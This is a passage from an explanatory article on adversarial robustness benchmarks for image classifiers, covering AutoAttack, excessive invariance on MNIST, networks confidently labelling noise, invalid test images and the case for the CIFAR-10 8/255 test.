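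Some defences depend on the dataset used to train them. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* reports that purifiers built on a generative model of CIFAR-10 do badly on CIFAR-100, because the generator tends to turn every image into one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### Images outside the test

A robust network can also be too insensitive to changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) altered MNIST digits so that people might see a different digit while the network's prediction stayed the same. In one set of 100 altered digits, people agreed that the label had changed for 14 and had stayed the same for 74. In the other set, they agreed on the original label for only 34.

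On the images that did change people's answers, the networks most robust to ordinary attacks agreed with people least often. Robust accuracy does not measure this disagreement, because it counts the original label as correct everywhere in the ball. A network can therefore gain points by answering "3" where people now see an 8.

The test also begins with real photographs, so it doesn't show how a network treats images that resemble nothing. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how many directions these images vary in, using

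$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal component. If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero in the others, then $d=k$.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a $d$ of about 10. The images that an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 confidently classified as one class had a $d$ of about 3,060, nearly the maximum of 3,072. Many of these images look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had a lower $d$, but even the most robust were far above the value for photographs.

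The comparison probably exaggerates the difference from human perception. People recognize cats in drawings and in noisy or strangely coloured pictures, so the images people accept as cats vary more than the cat photographs in CIFAR-10. Still, a network can have very high robust accuracy and confidently classify a patch of noise as a cat.

### The case for the benchmark

Madaan and colleagues call defence against a single kind of change an artificial setting, because a real attacker can use any method that works. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of security, but a weaker objection to the test itself, which is mainly useful for disproving claims. When a network fails against a known attack at 8/255, anyone with the weights can repeat the result, and re-evaluations of published defences exposed many false claims this way.

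AutoAttack, the standard attack, is also close to the best available for this test. Scionis and colleagues compared it with the combined results of all the attacks in their collection, using a scale where 100% means matching those results at every budget. It scored at least 98.6% on each of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞. Its lowest score in ℓ1 was 93.6%, so extending the test to that norm would require better attacks.

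Invalid images are not yet a serious problem for comparisons either. Even if the estimate of 727 invalid images is right, the record network could still gain 19 points on valid images alone. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the test, but the attack produces different images for each network, so people would have to check them again for every new defence. That would make the benchmark slower, more expensive and more subjective.

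Researchers also see the problem as a small version of a larger one. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up for aligning AI systems with human intentions, since in both cases a system has to behave well on far more inputs than anyone can check. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if nobody can make a ten-class classifier robust, making much larger models robust may be impractical. The analogy is loose, but if a defence fails on CIFAR-10, there should be a good reason to expect it to work on a harder task.

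Evaluators can narrow many of the benchmark's gaps without training another network. They can attack the same weights under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms and at several perturbation budgets, and publish those results beside the score at 8/255.
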